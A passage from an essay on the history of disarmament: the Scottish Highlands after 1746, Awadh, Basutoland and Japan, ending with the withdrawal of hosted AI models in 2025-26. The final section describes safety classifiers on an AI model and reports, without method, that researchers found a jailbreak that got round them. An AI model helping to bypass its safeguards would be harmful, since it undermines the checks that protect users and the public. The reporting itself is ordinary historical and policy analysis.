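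A man who did not pay his fine within a month had to serve as a soldier in America. If he was unfit to serve, he spent six months in prison and then had to find security for two years' good behaviour. A woman who hid arms went to prison for six months on top of her fine.

Under the Act of 1725 any man convicted went into the army, so the option of paying a fine was new. It helped only people who had £15, and Wade had found Highlanders too poor to pay £5.

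Parliament also made convictions easier. The Act of 1725 had required two witnesses and two justices of the peace, but one of each was now enough. The king could also appoint anyone to try cases in place of a justice, which dealt with Wade's problem that the Highlands had almost no justices. In 1747 the government also made several army officers justices in Highland counties, as Matthew Dziennik notes in *Under ye Lash of ye Law* (2021), a study of how officials enforced these laws.

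Parliament kept the rule that courts should presume tenants had hidden any weapon found on their premises, unless the tenants could convince the court, by oath or otherwise, that they knew nothing about it. Prosecutors therefore did not have to prove who owned a hidden musket, and householders had a good reason to check their own barns. The rule was also open to abuse. Informers received half the fine, so a neighbour with a grudge could in theory hide a pistol in someone's barn, report it and collect at least £7 10s.

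Peers and their sons, members of Parliament and the better-off commoners exempted in 1716 could keep their arms, and the king could license others. An amending Act of 1748 required people allowed to carry arms to swear loyalty to the king, according to its full title in the McCord Museum's *An Act to amend and enforce so much of an Act made*.

The disarming powers lasted seven years and then until the end of the next session of Parliament. According to *The anti-Jacobite legislation* (Neil's Legal Stuff, 2022), Parliament renewed them for another seven years. That would have taken them to about 1760. The time limit did not apply to the ban on Highland dress, because Parliament had placed the ban after the clause that set the limit.

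### General Bland's summons

Parliament had allowed summonses from 1 August 1746, but none reached the western Highlands and the Hebrides for almost two years. Many people there still hoped for another rising. In the autumn of 1746 a government agent, Patrick Campbell, found that the men of Appin, on the west coast, still expected a foreign landing and were ready to join it. The Jacobite Database of 1745's *The intelligence report from Patrick Campbell’s Highland venture, Autumn 1746* prints his findings.

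In October 1747 the king gave the task to Lieutenant-General Humphrey Bland, who commanded the army in Scotland and had fought at Culloden. Millar's *Note on the Proclamation for Disarming of the Highlands in 1746* describes the summons that Bland signed in Edinburgh on 25 April 1748 for the western parishes of Inverness-shire. Clerks had cut a printed form about three feet long in two and pasted in a handwritten slip listing the parishes and the places and days for handing in arms, so that they could use the same form anywhere in the Highlands.

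| Parishes | Posted on church door | Place of delivery | Day of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glenelg; Sleat, Strath, Portree and Snizort in Skye | 15 May | Bernera | 27 May |
| Kilmonivaig and Kilmallie | 15 May | Fort William | 3 June |
| Bracadale and the two Kilmuirs in Skye | 22 May | Dunvegan | 13 June |
| Ardnamurchan | 22 May | Ardnamurchan | 13 June |
| North Uist, South Uist, Barra and Harris | Not posted | North Uist church | 17 June |
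| Eigg, Muck, Canna and Rum (one parish) | 24 July | Bernera | 10 August |

Bernera was a barracks on the mainland opposite Skye, so people from Portree had to carry their guns across the island and then over a strait to surrender them. Skye had supplied the militia that plundered Glenmoriston for the government in 1746. Two years later Bland summoned every parish on the island, and only those covered by the exemptions could keep their arms.

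Seven men put up the copies. Starting on 22 June, they appeared at Inverness before Evan Baillie of Abriachan, a justice of the peace, and swore to what they had done. Lachlan McIntosh said he had fixed a full copy to the church doors of Kilmonivaig and Kilmallie on Sunday 15 May, within the hours the Act allowed. Three of the seven could not write their names. A county clerk who failed to record the oaths lost his job and paid a £50 fine.

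The summons process failed in the outer islands. The summons for the Uists, Barra and Harris went up only on the market cross in Inverness, which Millar puts about 120 miles from the nearest of them. Posting it there was enough only if somebody had forcibly stopped the messenger from reaching the church. There is no such obstruction in the oaths Millar summarises, so it looks as though nobody went.

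William Morison did reach the church for Eigg, Muck, Canna and Rum, but Millar dates his notice on the Inverness cross to 26 August, sixteen days after the islanders' deadline for delivering their arms. The Act required that notice at least eight days before the deadline. The summons was therefore legally doubtful in five of the sixteen parishes it covered, all of them islands. People there may have heard about it from Skye, but a prosecutor would have had trouble convicting anyone who said they had not.

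The sheet records who posted the summons, but not who came or what they brought. The government took great care to prove that it had asked for the weapons, but the oaths don't help us judge how many it received.

### The ban on Highland dress

Parliament forbade men and boys throughout Scotland to wear the plaid, the philabeg (little kilt), trews (close-fitting trousers), shoulder belts or any other part of "the Highland Garb", or to use tartan for coats. The ban was to start on 1 August 1747. It did not apply to women, officers or soldiers.

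Eagles writes that landowners and their families were also exempt, and MacDonald (2015) writes the same in *Act of Proscription 1746*, a paper on whether Parliament really banned tartan. The clause contains no such exemption. The mistake probably comes from the later Acts that delayed the ban. Parliament gave everyone except landowners until 25 December 1748 to give up plaids and kilts, and until 1 August 1749 for everything else. Landowners therefore had to change first, which was fair because they could afford new clothes. Lawrie (2017), in *The Punitive Legislation of 1746*, points out that the ban fell hardest on poor people, who had little money to buy Lowland clothes.

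Millar thought it remarkable that Parliament punished wearing a kilt more severely than having a sword. He concluded that it cared less about weapons than about destroying the Highlanders' national feeling. His comparison is right for a man with £15, who could pay the fine for a sword and go home but had to spend six months in prison for a kilt. A man who couldn't pay the fine faced an indefinite posting in America, and might well have preferred six months in prison.

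Other parts of the Act support Millar, though. Private schoolmasters had to register, take oaths and pray for the king by name. A schoolmaster who twice failed to do so faced transportation for life, while a man who twice hid a musket faced seven years. Parliament evidently took signs of disloyalty very seriously.

British officials of the period also called the dress "a sort of Military Dress". *«Highland Dress as a sort of Military Dress»*, Malkin's study of their reports, takes its title from that phrase. To them, a glen full of men in plaids may have looked like a regiment that had yet to receive its muskets. As with a carriage ban, officials could see whether people were obeying, even though they could not search every barn for weapons.

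Loyal Highlanders resented this more than almost anything else. The Gaelic poet Duncan Ban Macintyre, who had served in the government's Argyll militia, complained that Parliament had forced breeches on the Campbells who had fought for it.

### Evasion and enforcement

Some officials helped people get round the ban on Highland dress. In November 1748 James Erskine, the sheriff of Perthshire, wrote to Colin Campbell of Glenure with advice to pass on to Highlanders. They could sew their old plaids into the shape of a cloak, button it at the neck and throw one side over the shoulder, which would serve most of the purposes of a plaid. Wide trousers like a sailor's would be as good as a kilt for climbing hills. John Campbell of Cawdor, a member of Parliament, had a similar idea but wanted the trousers cut as short as a kilt.

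David Stewart of Garth, who wrote about the Highlanders in 1822, told stories of other ways around the law, which Mental Floss repeats. Some men wore kilts of plain cloth, which were still illegal, so they relied on a lenient magistrate. Others carried breeches over the shoulder on a stick, because the law did not say where on the body to wear them.

Stewart is unreliable. He also printed an oath that officers supposedly made Highlanders swear in 1747 and 1748, in which a man called down curses on his family if he ever owned a gun or wore tartan. Mackay repeats the oath as fact. MacDonald found no contemporary document to support it, and could not find it in the work by Samuel Johnson that Stewart cited.

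Courts sometimes enforced the ban on Highland dress. In October 1751 John MacKay of Rosshall, in Strathnaver in the far north, came before the sheriff at Inverness for wearing it and went to prison for six months. But in the 1790s a minister in an island parish reported that hats, short jackets and long trousers had replaced bonnets, short coats and philabegs (kilts) "in the course of the last 20 years". If he was right, men there were still wearing the kilt in the mid-1770s, a quarter of a century after it became illegal.

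There is less evidence about weapons. Dziennik cites a list of swords and guns that tenants handed in with their plaids and hose, so tenants on at least one estate gave up both weapons and Highland dress. Court records are patchy, especially for the Hebrides. Dziennik argues that the state was much weaker in the Highlands after 1746 than historians have tended to assume, and that chiefs soon learned to use the new laws for their own ends. In 1749 Scrymgeour, the sheriff of Inverness-shire, proposed a deputy for each of six districts, one of which was the whole of the Outer Hebrides.

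Samuel Johnson toured the region in 1773 and formed a very different impression of the disarmament. In *Political changes*, a chapter of the book he published two years later, he wrote that the law had worked "with efficacy beyond expectation" and that searchers had stripped every house of its defence. He thought earlier laws had failed because officials were lenient and owners were stubborn, but that after Culloden people were too frightened to resist and could inform on each other without danger.

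Johnson arrived twenty-five years after Bland's summons and spoke mostly to landowners and ministers, who could hardly have known about every hidden weapon. Informing was dangerous in Glenmoriston in 1746, but the seven men there were outlaws living in a cave, and their neighbours seem to have obeyed. Johnson was probably right that people no longer carried arms, which any traveller could see, but he is less reliable on whether they still owned them.

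### Why there was no further rising

The clans never rebelled again, and historians have disagreed about how much credit the Act deserves. Robert Chambers, a nineteenth-century historian of the rising, thought the Act had made the Highlanders hate the government more. If they later became good subjects, he wrote, "no part of the blessing" was due to it. Millar replied that the Act had achieved its purpose by making Jacobitism harmless.

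Chambers and Millar disagree less than they seem to. Chambers accepted that the Act had effectively prevented the clans from taking the field again, and Millar claimed no more than that. The Act could have this effect without making the clans more loyal to the king.

Both may have given the confiscation too much credit. Parliament had tried it twice before, yet a large part of the region took up arms in 1745. The new Act was better drafted, but the obvious difference in 1746 was that the government had just destroyed the Jacobite army and burned the houses of many of its supporters. Johnson, who admired the results, put the defeat first. Culloden lowered *V* in the owner's choice, because a musket kept for the next rising is worth much less to a man who no longer expects one.

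Soldiers then stayed in the Highlands. Loudoun raised twelve independent companies of Highlanders for the government, and according to the Jacobite Database of 1745, he placed men in the Isles to hamper Jacobites and bandits. Patrols made it safer to inform and harder to steal cattle, as Wade's companies had done in the 1720s.

Johnson argued that a government may forbid people to defend themselves only if it can defend them, and that on the islands it could not. A chief in Skye told him that fifty armed men could ravage the country without resistance. The crew of a small enemy ship could have done it. Johnson nevertheless thought that most Highlanders were safer than before, because invasions were rare and quarrels between armed neighbours had been constant. Electric Scotland similarly says that disarming made fatal brawls extremely rare.

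Parliament also set out to weaken the chiefs. An Act that took effect on 25 March 1748 abolished the private courts in which many landowners had judged the people on their estates, and compensated the owners. Small local courts, called baron courts, survived, but they could only fine a man up to £1 or put him in the stocks for three hours. A separate Act ended ward-holding, a form of land tenure that had once required military service.

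Lawrie believes that the loss of the courts directly weakened the chiefs' ability to raise men. Neil's Legal Stuff disagrees, noting that many chiefs had never had such courts and that almost none of the men in a clan regiment held land by military tenure. They followed their chief because of a personal bond that Parliament could not abolish. When Johnson asked what would happen if somebody committed a crime on one of the smaller islands, which had no legal officer, he was told that the laird would seize the offender as before.

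The objection is strong, but the personal bond was weakening too. Johnson thought the compensation had given chiefs a taste for money. They raised rents, evicted tenants who would not pay, and let land to strangers. The threat of eviction had been one way to fill a regiment, but after 1748 chiefs increasingly used it to get more rent. By the 1770s whole neighbourhoods were leaving for America. The new courts may have helped cause this, though Neil's Legal Stuff attributes the end of the clans to wider economic change.

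The government took the leading rebels' estates, and in 1749 it sent an official named Bruce to survey them, according to Lang in *The Highlands of Scotland in 1750*. Forfeiture had not worked in the 1720s, when the Mackenzies kept paying rent to their exiled earl. But this time soldiers were close by, and the clans had lost many men. Around 1752 the Jacobite Macdonald of Lochgarry told Charles how many fighters each clan could supply for a new rising. He promised 500 Camerons, compared with 900 in 1745.

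Lochgarry's list casts doubt on whether the Act had settled the matter, because he still expected thousands of disarmed Highlanders to fight. He may have been too hopeful. The men of Appin were waiting for a foreign landing in 1746, but no foreign army came to the Highlands again, so the government's measures were never tested by a rising, as Wade's had been when they failed in 1745.

The defeat at Culloden and the soldiers who stayed on probably explain most of the peace in the first ten years. Confiscating weapons also helped, because a new rising would have needed someone to land weapons as well as troops. The chiefs' position changed more slowly, and that change mattered more later.

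### Highland regiments and the repeal of 1782

From 1757 to 1760 William Pitt, the minister directing Britain's war against France, raised several Highland regiments. Country Life notes that the army already had one, the Black Watch, which it had formed in 1739 to police the Highlands. Eleven years after Culloden, the government was giving muskets to the people it had disarmed, on condition that they used them in America and Europe. It let the soldiers wear kilts, partly to attract recruits.

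People in England spoke of 70,000 Highlanders fighting in America. A minister, probably one of the parish clergy Johnson met on his tour, told him that no more than 12,000 had ever taken the field. Even 12,000 is about as many men as Wade had counted in all the hostile clans in 1724, although the recruits came from friendly clans too. Many never returned. Johnson heard that 76 of the 1,200 men in the old Highland regiment had come back to Scotland.

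The regiments came too late to explain why the Highlands were quiet before 1757. After that, they gave young men who wanted to fight a lawful way to do it, under officers who answered to the king. They also turned the kilt from the uniform of a rebel army into that of a British one, which made the ban on civilians wearing it look rather silly.

Parliament repealed the ban in 1782, largely because of the Duke of Montrose's efforts. A proclamation told Highlanders that they were "no longer bound down to the unmanly dress of the Lowlander". Lawrie writes that by then poor Highlanders had stopped wearing the plaid and kilt. Wealthier Scots, including the grandsons of chiefs, formed clubs to promote them.

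## Later campaigns in India, Basutoland and Japan

Parliament's last attempt to disarm the Highlands followed a military victory. The British in India also put down a rising before they collected weapons in the northern province of Awadh. The Cape Colony tried to disarm Basutoland in 1880 without first defeating its people, and started a war it couldn't win. Japan had already surrendered when the Allies occupied it in 1945, and by the next spring Japanese police had collected more than two and a half million weapons.

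### Awadh after the rising of 1857

The East India Company, which ruled much of India on Britain's behalf, annexed the kingdom of Awadh (Oudh or Oude to the British) in 1856. Powerful landholders called talukdars dominated the countryside and had their own militias and mud forts. Mukherjee (1980), in *The Rebellion in Awadh, 1857-58*, shows that the first British tax settlement cut the talukdars' holdings nearly in half. In 1857 the Company's Indian soldiers mutinied. Most men in its Bengal army came from Awadh, and the revolt soon spread to the villages there.

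Mukherjee lists the talukdars of southern Awadh and concludes that nearly all of them took part in the rebellion, although some stayed out or helped the British. Lal Madho Singh of Amethi could reportedly gather 10,000 fighting men in a few hours. Another talukdar's fort was the rebels' main workshop for gun carriages. British officials later estimated that southern Awadh had 60,000 men under arms, not counting the mutinous soldiers, and as many as 300 cannon in forts scattered through the jungle.

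In March 1858, when the army was about to retake Lucknow, the capital of Oudh, the governor-general, Lord Canning, sent a proclamation to be published once the city fell. *Lord Canning's Oudh Proclamation*, a chapter from a history of the rising, sets out its terms. Canning confiscated all the land in the province, except the estates of six loyal landholders and of any others who could show they had been loyal. Chiefs and landowners who submitted at once and surrendered their arms would keep their lives and their honour, unless they had murdered English people. For anything more, including their land, they had to rely on the government's mercy.

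Sir James Outram, the chief commissioner of Awadh, thought these terms would prolong the war. He doubted that even a dozen landowners had given the rebels no help, so the confiscation would hit almost all of them. He expected the talukdars to go home and fight a guerrilla war that would kill thousands of Europeans, but argued that they would help restore order if they were sure of keeping their land. Canning would not promise that much, but he let Outram add that people who came forward promptly and helped could expect generous treatment, and perhaps their old rights back.

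Outram was in effect worried about *S*, the loss an owner expects from coming forward. A talukdar who would lose his estate whether or not he surrendered had little reason to hand over his cannon. Canning's addition lowered *S* while keeping the threat. Land suited this kind of bargaining well, because an owner cannot hide an estate and a government can return as much of it as it likes. Canning made a similar point when he defended the proclamation, writing that confiscation could be as light or as severe as the offence required.

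In practice the government came close to doing what Outram wanted. In July 1859 Sir Charles Wood, the minister for India, told the Commons that many talukdars had submitted in the ten months after the British retook Lucknow. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said the government had confiscated very few estates, and none whose owner had accepted the terms on offer. Most of the talukdars who submitted had led private armies against the British, and they got their land back on condition that they actively helped with policing.

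Mukherjee finds that talukdars gave in only when British forces were too strong in their own neighbourhood, so the promise of land was not enough by itself. He also finds that the rebels were still fairly well coordinated at the end of 1858. Some talukdars hedged. By September 1858 Hanuman Baksh of Domeepur had retired into his fort and sent an agent to the British. Raja Hindpal Singh surrendered after Lucknow fell, then got back in touch with the rebels.

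The army destroyed forts as it advanced. A despatch in The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, describes landholders submitting throughout the Baiswara region while a brigade moved slowly up the river Gumti, pulling down forts. Forts were much easier to find than muskets. Most forts in Awadh had no cover against shells, so they were little use against a regular army, but they had presumably helped against tax collectors and neighbours. A talukdar who lost his fort became easier to govern, even if his tenants still had hidden guns.

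Officials disarmed ordinary villagers in Awadh, the Punjab and the North-Western Provinces under a temporary Act of 1857. In June 1860 legislators in Calcutta noticed a mistake in the replacement bill, which one member called an arming bill. It would have let people disarmed under the old Act lawfully take up their weapons again, and magistrates would have had no power to stop them.

Some politicians thought the government should have disarmed Awadh as soon as it annexed the province. In the Commons that same month, a member named Vansittart said that a British official there had recommended doing so and dismantling hundreds of forts. He believed these measures would have prevented or greatly reduced the siege of Lucknow and the massacre of Europeans at Kanpur. But Kanpur was outside Awadh, and in both places mutinous soldiers began the fighting with weapons the Company had issued them. Disarming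 the talukdars would have made the besieging forces smaller, since several of them sent men to Lucknow and at least two helped the rebels at Kanpur.

### Gujarat and the Indian Arms Act

Vansittart was speaking in a debate about Gujarat, in western India, where officials were disarming people who had mostly not rebelled. Hansard reports that Henry Baillie, who opened the debate, accepted that rebels in Awadh should lose their arms after a fair fight. He objected to disarming people who had stayed quiet despite every temptation to revolt.

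Baillie read from an 1859 letter by an officer in India, who described inexperienced young men tying villagers up and flogging them to make them say where they had hidden their arms. The officer added that the flogging sometimes produced nothing. Baillie also said that officials had burned whole villages on suspicion of hiding weapons, in the territory of a prince allied with Britain. His only evidence about the flogging came from this one unnamed officer, but no other speaker denied it. Vansittart called such things "isolated cases of hardship".

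Flogging people to make them surrender weapons punishes a man who has none as severely as a man who refuses to give his up. The man without a weapon can stop the flogging only by getting one from somewhere and handing it in, so officials who count the weapons surrendered may think the method is working.

Wood replied that the disarming was a precaution and that it had worked. He said that when the rebel commander Tantia Tope went to Gujarat to raise a revolt, the people were willing to join him but had no arms. Baillie thought this was guesswork. He understood that villagers handed over their old and useless weapons and kept the good ones, and that officers had turned to harsh measures because they knew this. If Baillie was right, Tantia Tope probably failed for some other reason, perhaps because villagers had seen the rebels lose almost everywhere else.

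Colonel Sykes, a former director of the East India Company, made the same complaint as the loyal clans in the Highlands. He said the British could not disarm everyone in the states that Indian princes still ruled, so peaceful people who obeyed would be at the mercy of armed bands.

In 1878 the government of India replaced its emergency measures with a permanent Arms Act for the whole of British India. Indians generally needed a licence to own a gun or carry weapons. Europeans did not, and the government also exempted some Indians, including the Kodavas of Coorg, a small hill district in the south that had supported the British. The British were exempting their supporters, as Machiavelli had advised, but they did so permanently and partly by race, so an Indian who had fought for them might still need a licence.

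### The Basuto Gun War

The Cape Colony, in southern Africa, passed its own law in the same year. It had just fought the last of nine wars against the Xhosa on its eastern frontier. According to Eloff's *Die beleid en optrede van die Vrystaatse regering gedurende die ontwapeningsoorlog*, the Cape parliament decided in May 1878 to end the free trade in guns and ammunition with Black people. In August it passed the Peace Preservation Act, which gave the government power to call in guns district by district.

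The colony also governed Basutoland, the mountainous country now called Lesotho, home of the Basotho. During the 1870s thousands of Basotho men walked to the diamond fields at Kimberley and worked there for months, often to buy a gun. They bought the guns openly, with wages from white employers. The Basotho remembered losing much of their best farmland in the 1860s to the Orange Free State, the neighboring Boer republic. In 1879 many of them had helped the Cape put down a rebel chief in the south of Basutoland, so the order to disarm seemed a poor reward.

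At a national meeting, the Basotho had told the Cape's prime minister, Gordon Sprigg, their views with "courtesy and straightforwardness", according to *Eugene Casalis to Frederick Chesson, 13 January 1880*. Casalis had helped to found the French Protestant mission in Basutoland, and Chesson was a campaigner in London. Casalis expected Sprigg to go ahead without delay unless the British government positively forbade it.

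Sprigg went ahead in April 1880, when his government applied the Act to Basutoland and told people to give up their guns before 21 May or risk heavy fines. An auction catalogue, Christie's *The Basutoland Rebellion (The Gun War), 1880-81*, quotes letters he had written that February and March. In them he blamed the opposition on "a few white agitators, principally traders", and thought that without them disarmament would go through with the greatest of ease. He also told his officials that if Letsie, the paramount chief, asked about people who did not obey, they should say the government would pay for guns handed in before the set day but not for any handed in later.

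This was a better offer than Parliament's in 1716, which had paid only people who could pass as loyal. If *C* is the compensation, an owner surrenders the gun when

*p* × *F* + *C* > *V* + *S*

Suppose a farmer's gun is worth 10 to him and his expected penalty for keeping it is 12. If he is offered compensation of 5, surrendering the gun avoids the penalty and brings him the payment, for a total benefit of 17. He should give it up if he loses nothing else by doing so.

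Giving up a gun was much riskier in Basutoland, because neighbours who kept theirs might rob those who obeyed. Letsie told his people to obey, but his brother Masopha and his son Lerotholi, who both had large followings, refused. Suppose the farmer has cattle worth 40 and sees a one in four chance that armed men will take them once he has no gun. *S* is then 10, the right side rises to 20, and he keeps the gun. The danger came from other Basotho, rather than from the army as in the Highlands after Culloden, and the government could remove it only by protecting everyone who obeyed.

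It could not do that. Followers of the rebel chiefs drove many of those who had complied off their land and took their cattle, and some fled to the magistrates' stations for safety. Anyone still undecided could see that keeping a gun and joining the rebels was safer than obeying.

Fighting began in September 1880. According to *The Gun War 1880-1881*, an entry in an online database of wars, the Basotho held defensive positions in rugged mountains and held off the inefficient Cape forces. In October they ambushed a column at Qalabani and killed or wounded 39 soldiers. The Cape was also dealing with a rising in the Transkei, on the other side of the mountains.

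The war ruined what chance the government had of enforcing disarmament, because its officials could not search villages that its army could not reach. If the farmer's chance of being caught falls from one in five to one in twenty, the expected penalty drops from 12 to 3. Even with the compensation, which Sprigg had already stopped offering, the farmer's total incentive to surrender the gun is 8, less than the gun is worth.

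By early 1881 the Basotho were still undefeated in open battle, and both sides accepted Sir Hercules Robinson, the British governor at the Cape, as arbitrator. He ruled that the Basotho could keep their guns if they registered them and paid for an annual licence. They also had to pay a fine in cattle and compensate people who had lost property because they stayed loyal. Many chiefs were slow to comply, and the Cape never recovered its authority. In 1884 it handed Basutoland to the British government, which ruled mainly through the chiefs and left most of the guns alone.

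The Tokugawa shoguns had managed village guns with something like a register and licences. Sprigg might have got a similar system in 1879 without a war. The Basotho would probably have disliked paying for licences, but they would have had much less reason to fight, and nobody would have had to give up a gun while his neighbour kept one. By 1881 they had beaten the government that was supposed to issue the licences, so they were less willing to apply for them.

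### Army guns and swords in Meiji Japan

Japan's Meiji government, which took power in 1868, made two rules that English accounts often conflate. The Regulations to Control Firearms of 1872 banned civilians from having military-style guns without a licence. Owners had to register these guns, and officials marked them. The regulations did not cover hunting guns, as Enomoto points out, so villagers could keep the guns they used against boar. The government wanted to know who had weapons that could be used against its new army, and a farmer's old matchlock posed little threat to it.

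The Sword Abolishment Edict of 1876 banned carrying swords in public. Warriors could still keep their swords at home, and the edict did not restrict carrying other weapons, such as spears. Samurai Revolution, an online exhibit about the samurai sword, describes the edict more broadly as outlawing swords, and Kopel treats it as the end of the warriors' right to bear arms.

The government moved toward this ban slowly. Samurai Revolution describes two earlier edicts, one forbidding peasants to carry swords or dress as samurai, and another limiting when samurai could wear theirs. In 1869 a proposal to make wearing two swords optional failed in the new assembly. Many samurai were furious at these changes, and some used their swords to assassinate officials behind the reforms. The 1876 edict at least made it easier for police to notice such men if they wore their swords in the street.

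The following year, samurai from Satsuma, in southern Kyushu, rebelled. Some of them refused on principle to use guns. The rebels of 1884 in the hills west of Tokyo had no objection to using guns.

### The Occupation's collection

In August and September 1945 the Allied commander ordered the Japanese government to collect "all arms" from civilians. Some had been soldiers until a few weeks before, and the Allies feared that others might resist the Occupation. The government tried and failed to have swords exempted. The interior ministry then told the police in each prefecture to collect weapons, but to let people keep hunting guns they needed and swords of real artistic value.

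In late September the ministry told owners to bring in their ordinary swords voluntarily for the police to store, which left some hope of getting them back. But in October the Allies insisted that the weapons go to American military headquarters, and that the police strictly control the hunting guns and artistic swords that people kept. In November the ministry ordered the police to inspect every household.

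Unlike Hideyoshi's officials, the police already had registers of civilian guns and could use neighbourhood associations, the small groups of households through which the government had handed out rations and instructions during the war. The associations spread the news of each collection and got people to take part. Member households were used to watching each other, which probably made it harder to keep a rifle secretly.

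Allied troops did some of the searching. Enomoto cites records from three prefectures in which soldiers patrolled by car and inspected homes. The rumours about special detectors and courts martial must have helped too, though they also led some people to bury their weapons, which then could not be counted.

By the end of March 1946 the police had recorded these weapons:

| Weapon | Number collected |
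|---|---|
| Japanese swords | 897,786 |
| Bayonets | 582,106 |
| Rifles | 395,891 |
| Hunting rifles | 384,212 |
| Sabres | 239,160 |
| Spears | 144,407 |
| Machine guns | 22,994 |
| Handguns | 11,916 |
| Autocannons | 560 |
| Cannons | 243 |

These come to about 2.68 million, and the collection went on after March. Blades and spears make up about 70 per cent of them.

The total is a poor measure of what Japanese families had kept since the samurai period. The machine guns, the cannon, most of the bayonets and many of the rifles and sabres must have come from the armed forces. Some of the 897,786 Japanese swords were probably modern ones made for officers, who had carried swords in the war.

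Hunting rifles are better evidence about civilians. The police collected nearly 400,000 of them, even though their orders exempted guns that people needed. Almost half of the rifles, handguns and machine guns in the returns were hunting guns. The number of hunting guns contradicts the belief, held by Kopel and others, that the Japanese had lost interest in guns centuries earlier.

The spears may be the most telling item. No army of the 1940s issued them, so most had presumably been in private homes for a long time, unless the police also counted the bamboo spears with which civilians had drilled in 1945. Hideyoshi had forbidden farmers to own spears in 1588, and the figure shows that no later government had removed them all from private homes. It does not prove that farmers had defied his ban, since many of the families that still had spears were probably descended from samurai, whom he had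 never tried to disarm.

Japan had more than 70 million people, so the police had collected about one Japanese sword for every eighty people. That is a far lower rate than Hideyoshi's officials achieved in their county in Kaga. Some of the difference is due to the exemption for artistic swords, which gave anyone with an old family blade good reason to claim it was artistic. People also buried swords, though nobody knows how many.

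### A law for a defeated enemy

The Occupation collected most of these weapons before Japan had a general law against owning them. In June 1946, after consulting closely with the Allies, the interior ministry issued an ordinance banning civilians from possessing guns, ammunition and swords. People could still apply for a licence to keep a hunting gun, a valuable artistic sword or gunpowder for industrial use. Those who had handed in their weapons the previous autumn now knew that their neighbours could not lawfully rearm.

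The government replaced this ordinance with a new one in 1950, which stayed in force when Japan regained its independence on 28 April 1952. A 1958 law replaced that ordinance and, with amendments, is still in force. Officials have changed the details of licensing several times but have kept the general ban.

Enomoto points out that the United States, whose own constitution protects a right to bear arms, in effect founded one of the strictest gun laws in the world. American officers wanted to disarm a former enemy, and Japanese citizens had no say in the law's design. No elected Japanese government had tried to disarm the population, but foreign soldiers did so by searching houses after the country's total defeat. Kopel's theory that such laws need a dictatorship is therefore partly right, although he attributed the Japanese law to the wrong rulers.

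After the Occupation ended in 1952, Japan could have returned to the rules of 1872 and 1876, but its elected governments chose to keep the Occupation's ban. By then most people had no gun to get back, and the police were there to deal with robbers. Farmers and hunters could still get a licence for a gun to shoot boar.

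## How hosted AI models were withdrawn in 2025 and 2026

A company can withdraw a hosted AI model without visiting any of its users, whereas Japanese police in 1945 had to search for weapons house to house.

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers its developer sets by training it. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on computers it controls. Users with accounts type requests or have programs send them through an API (an interface that lets one piece of software use another), and the provider's computers return answers. Users never see the weights, the design or the source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If the provider stops answering requests for a model, everyone loses access at once, including businesses that have built it into their products.

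A personal AI agent may therefore stop working when a provider turns off the remote model that makes its decisions, even if the owner's files, passwords and instructions are stored on a laptop. The owner can usually connect the agent to another model, though the agent may then work less well.

### GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT, on 7 August 2025 for ordinary commercial reasons. The model had been available there for more than a year, and many people liked its warm, chatty manner. OpenAI released GPT-5 the same day and also removed several other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, so the company was still running it.

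Users complained at once. Some had built work routines around GPT-4o, and others thought of it as a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that paying subscribers would get it back. A few days later he wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models they depended on had been a mistake.

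OpenAI gave people more warning the second time, announcing in late January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed longer to adjust and preferred its style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that share could have been several hundred thousand people. Many of them protested again, but OpenAI withdrew the model anyway.

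Highlanders who objected to losing their swords could bury them, but GPT-4o's users could save only their old conversations, not the model. Their only recourse was to complain or cancel their subscriptions. This worked in August 2025, when OpenAI wanted to keep them as customers, but failed in February 2026, when there were probably far fewer of them. It would presumably be even less effective if the company had no choice about the withdrawal.

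### One model with two sets of safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, switched off two models it did not want to withdraw. In April it had announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar.

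The programme grew quickly. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), it began with 12 partners and then added about 40 more American companies. Officials later approved a list of 111 organisations from Anthropic, many of them abroad. The company then told them it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, according to a source close to Anthropic, but the episode damaged trust. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before the June release.

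Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused contract terms allowing any lawful use of its models, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the two models share an underlying model. Fable had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. To leave a margin for error, Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too.

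Fable differed from Mythos roughly as a Tokugawa farmer's gun, loaded with only powder to scare animals, differed from a hunter's gun loaded with a ball. Jailbreaking Fable, which meant wording requests to get round its safeguards, was like adding a ball to the farmer's gun.

### The letter of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak within days, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on a call with White House officials on 11 June, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

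The two sides gave different but mostly compatible accounts of what happened next. Officials asked for a withdrawal, and Anthropic thought the evidence too weak to justify one. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the company was told on a call at 1 pm to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, but was given no details of it. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow.

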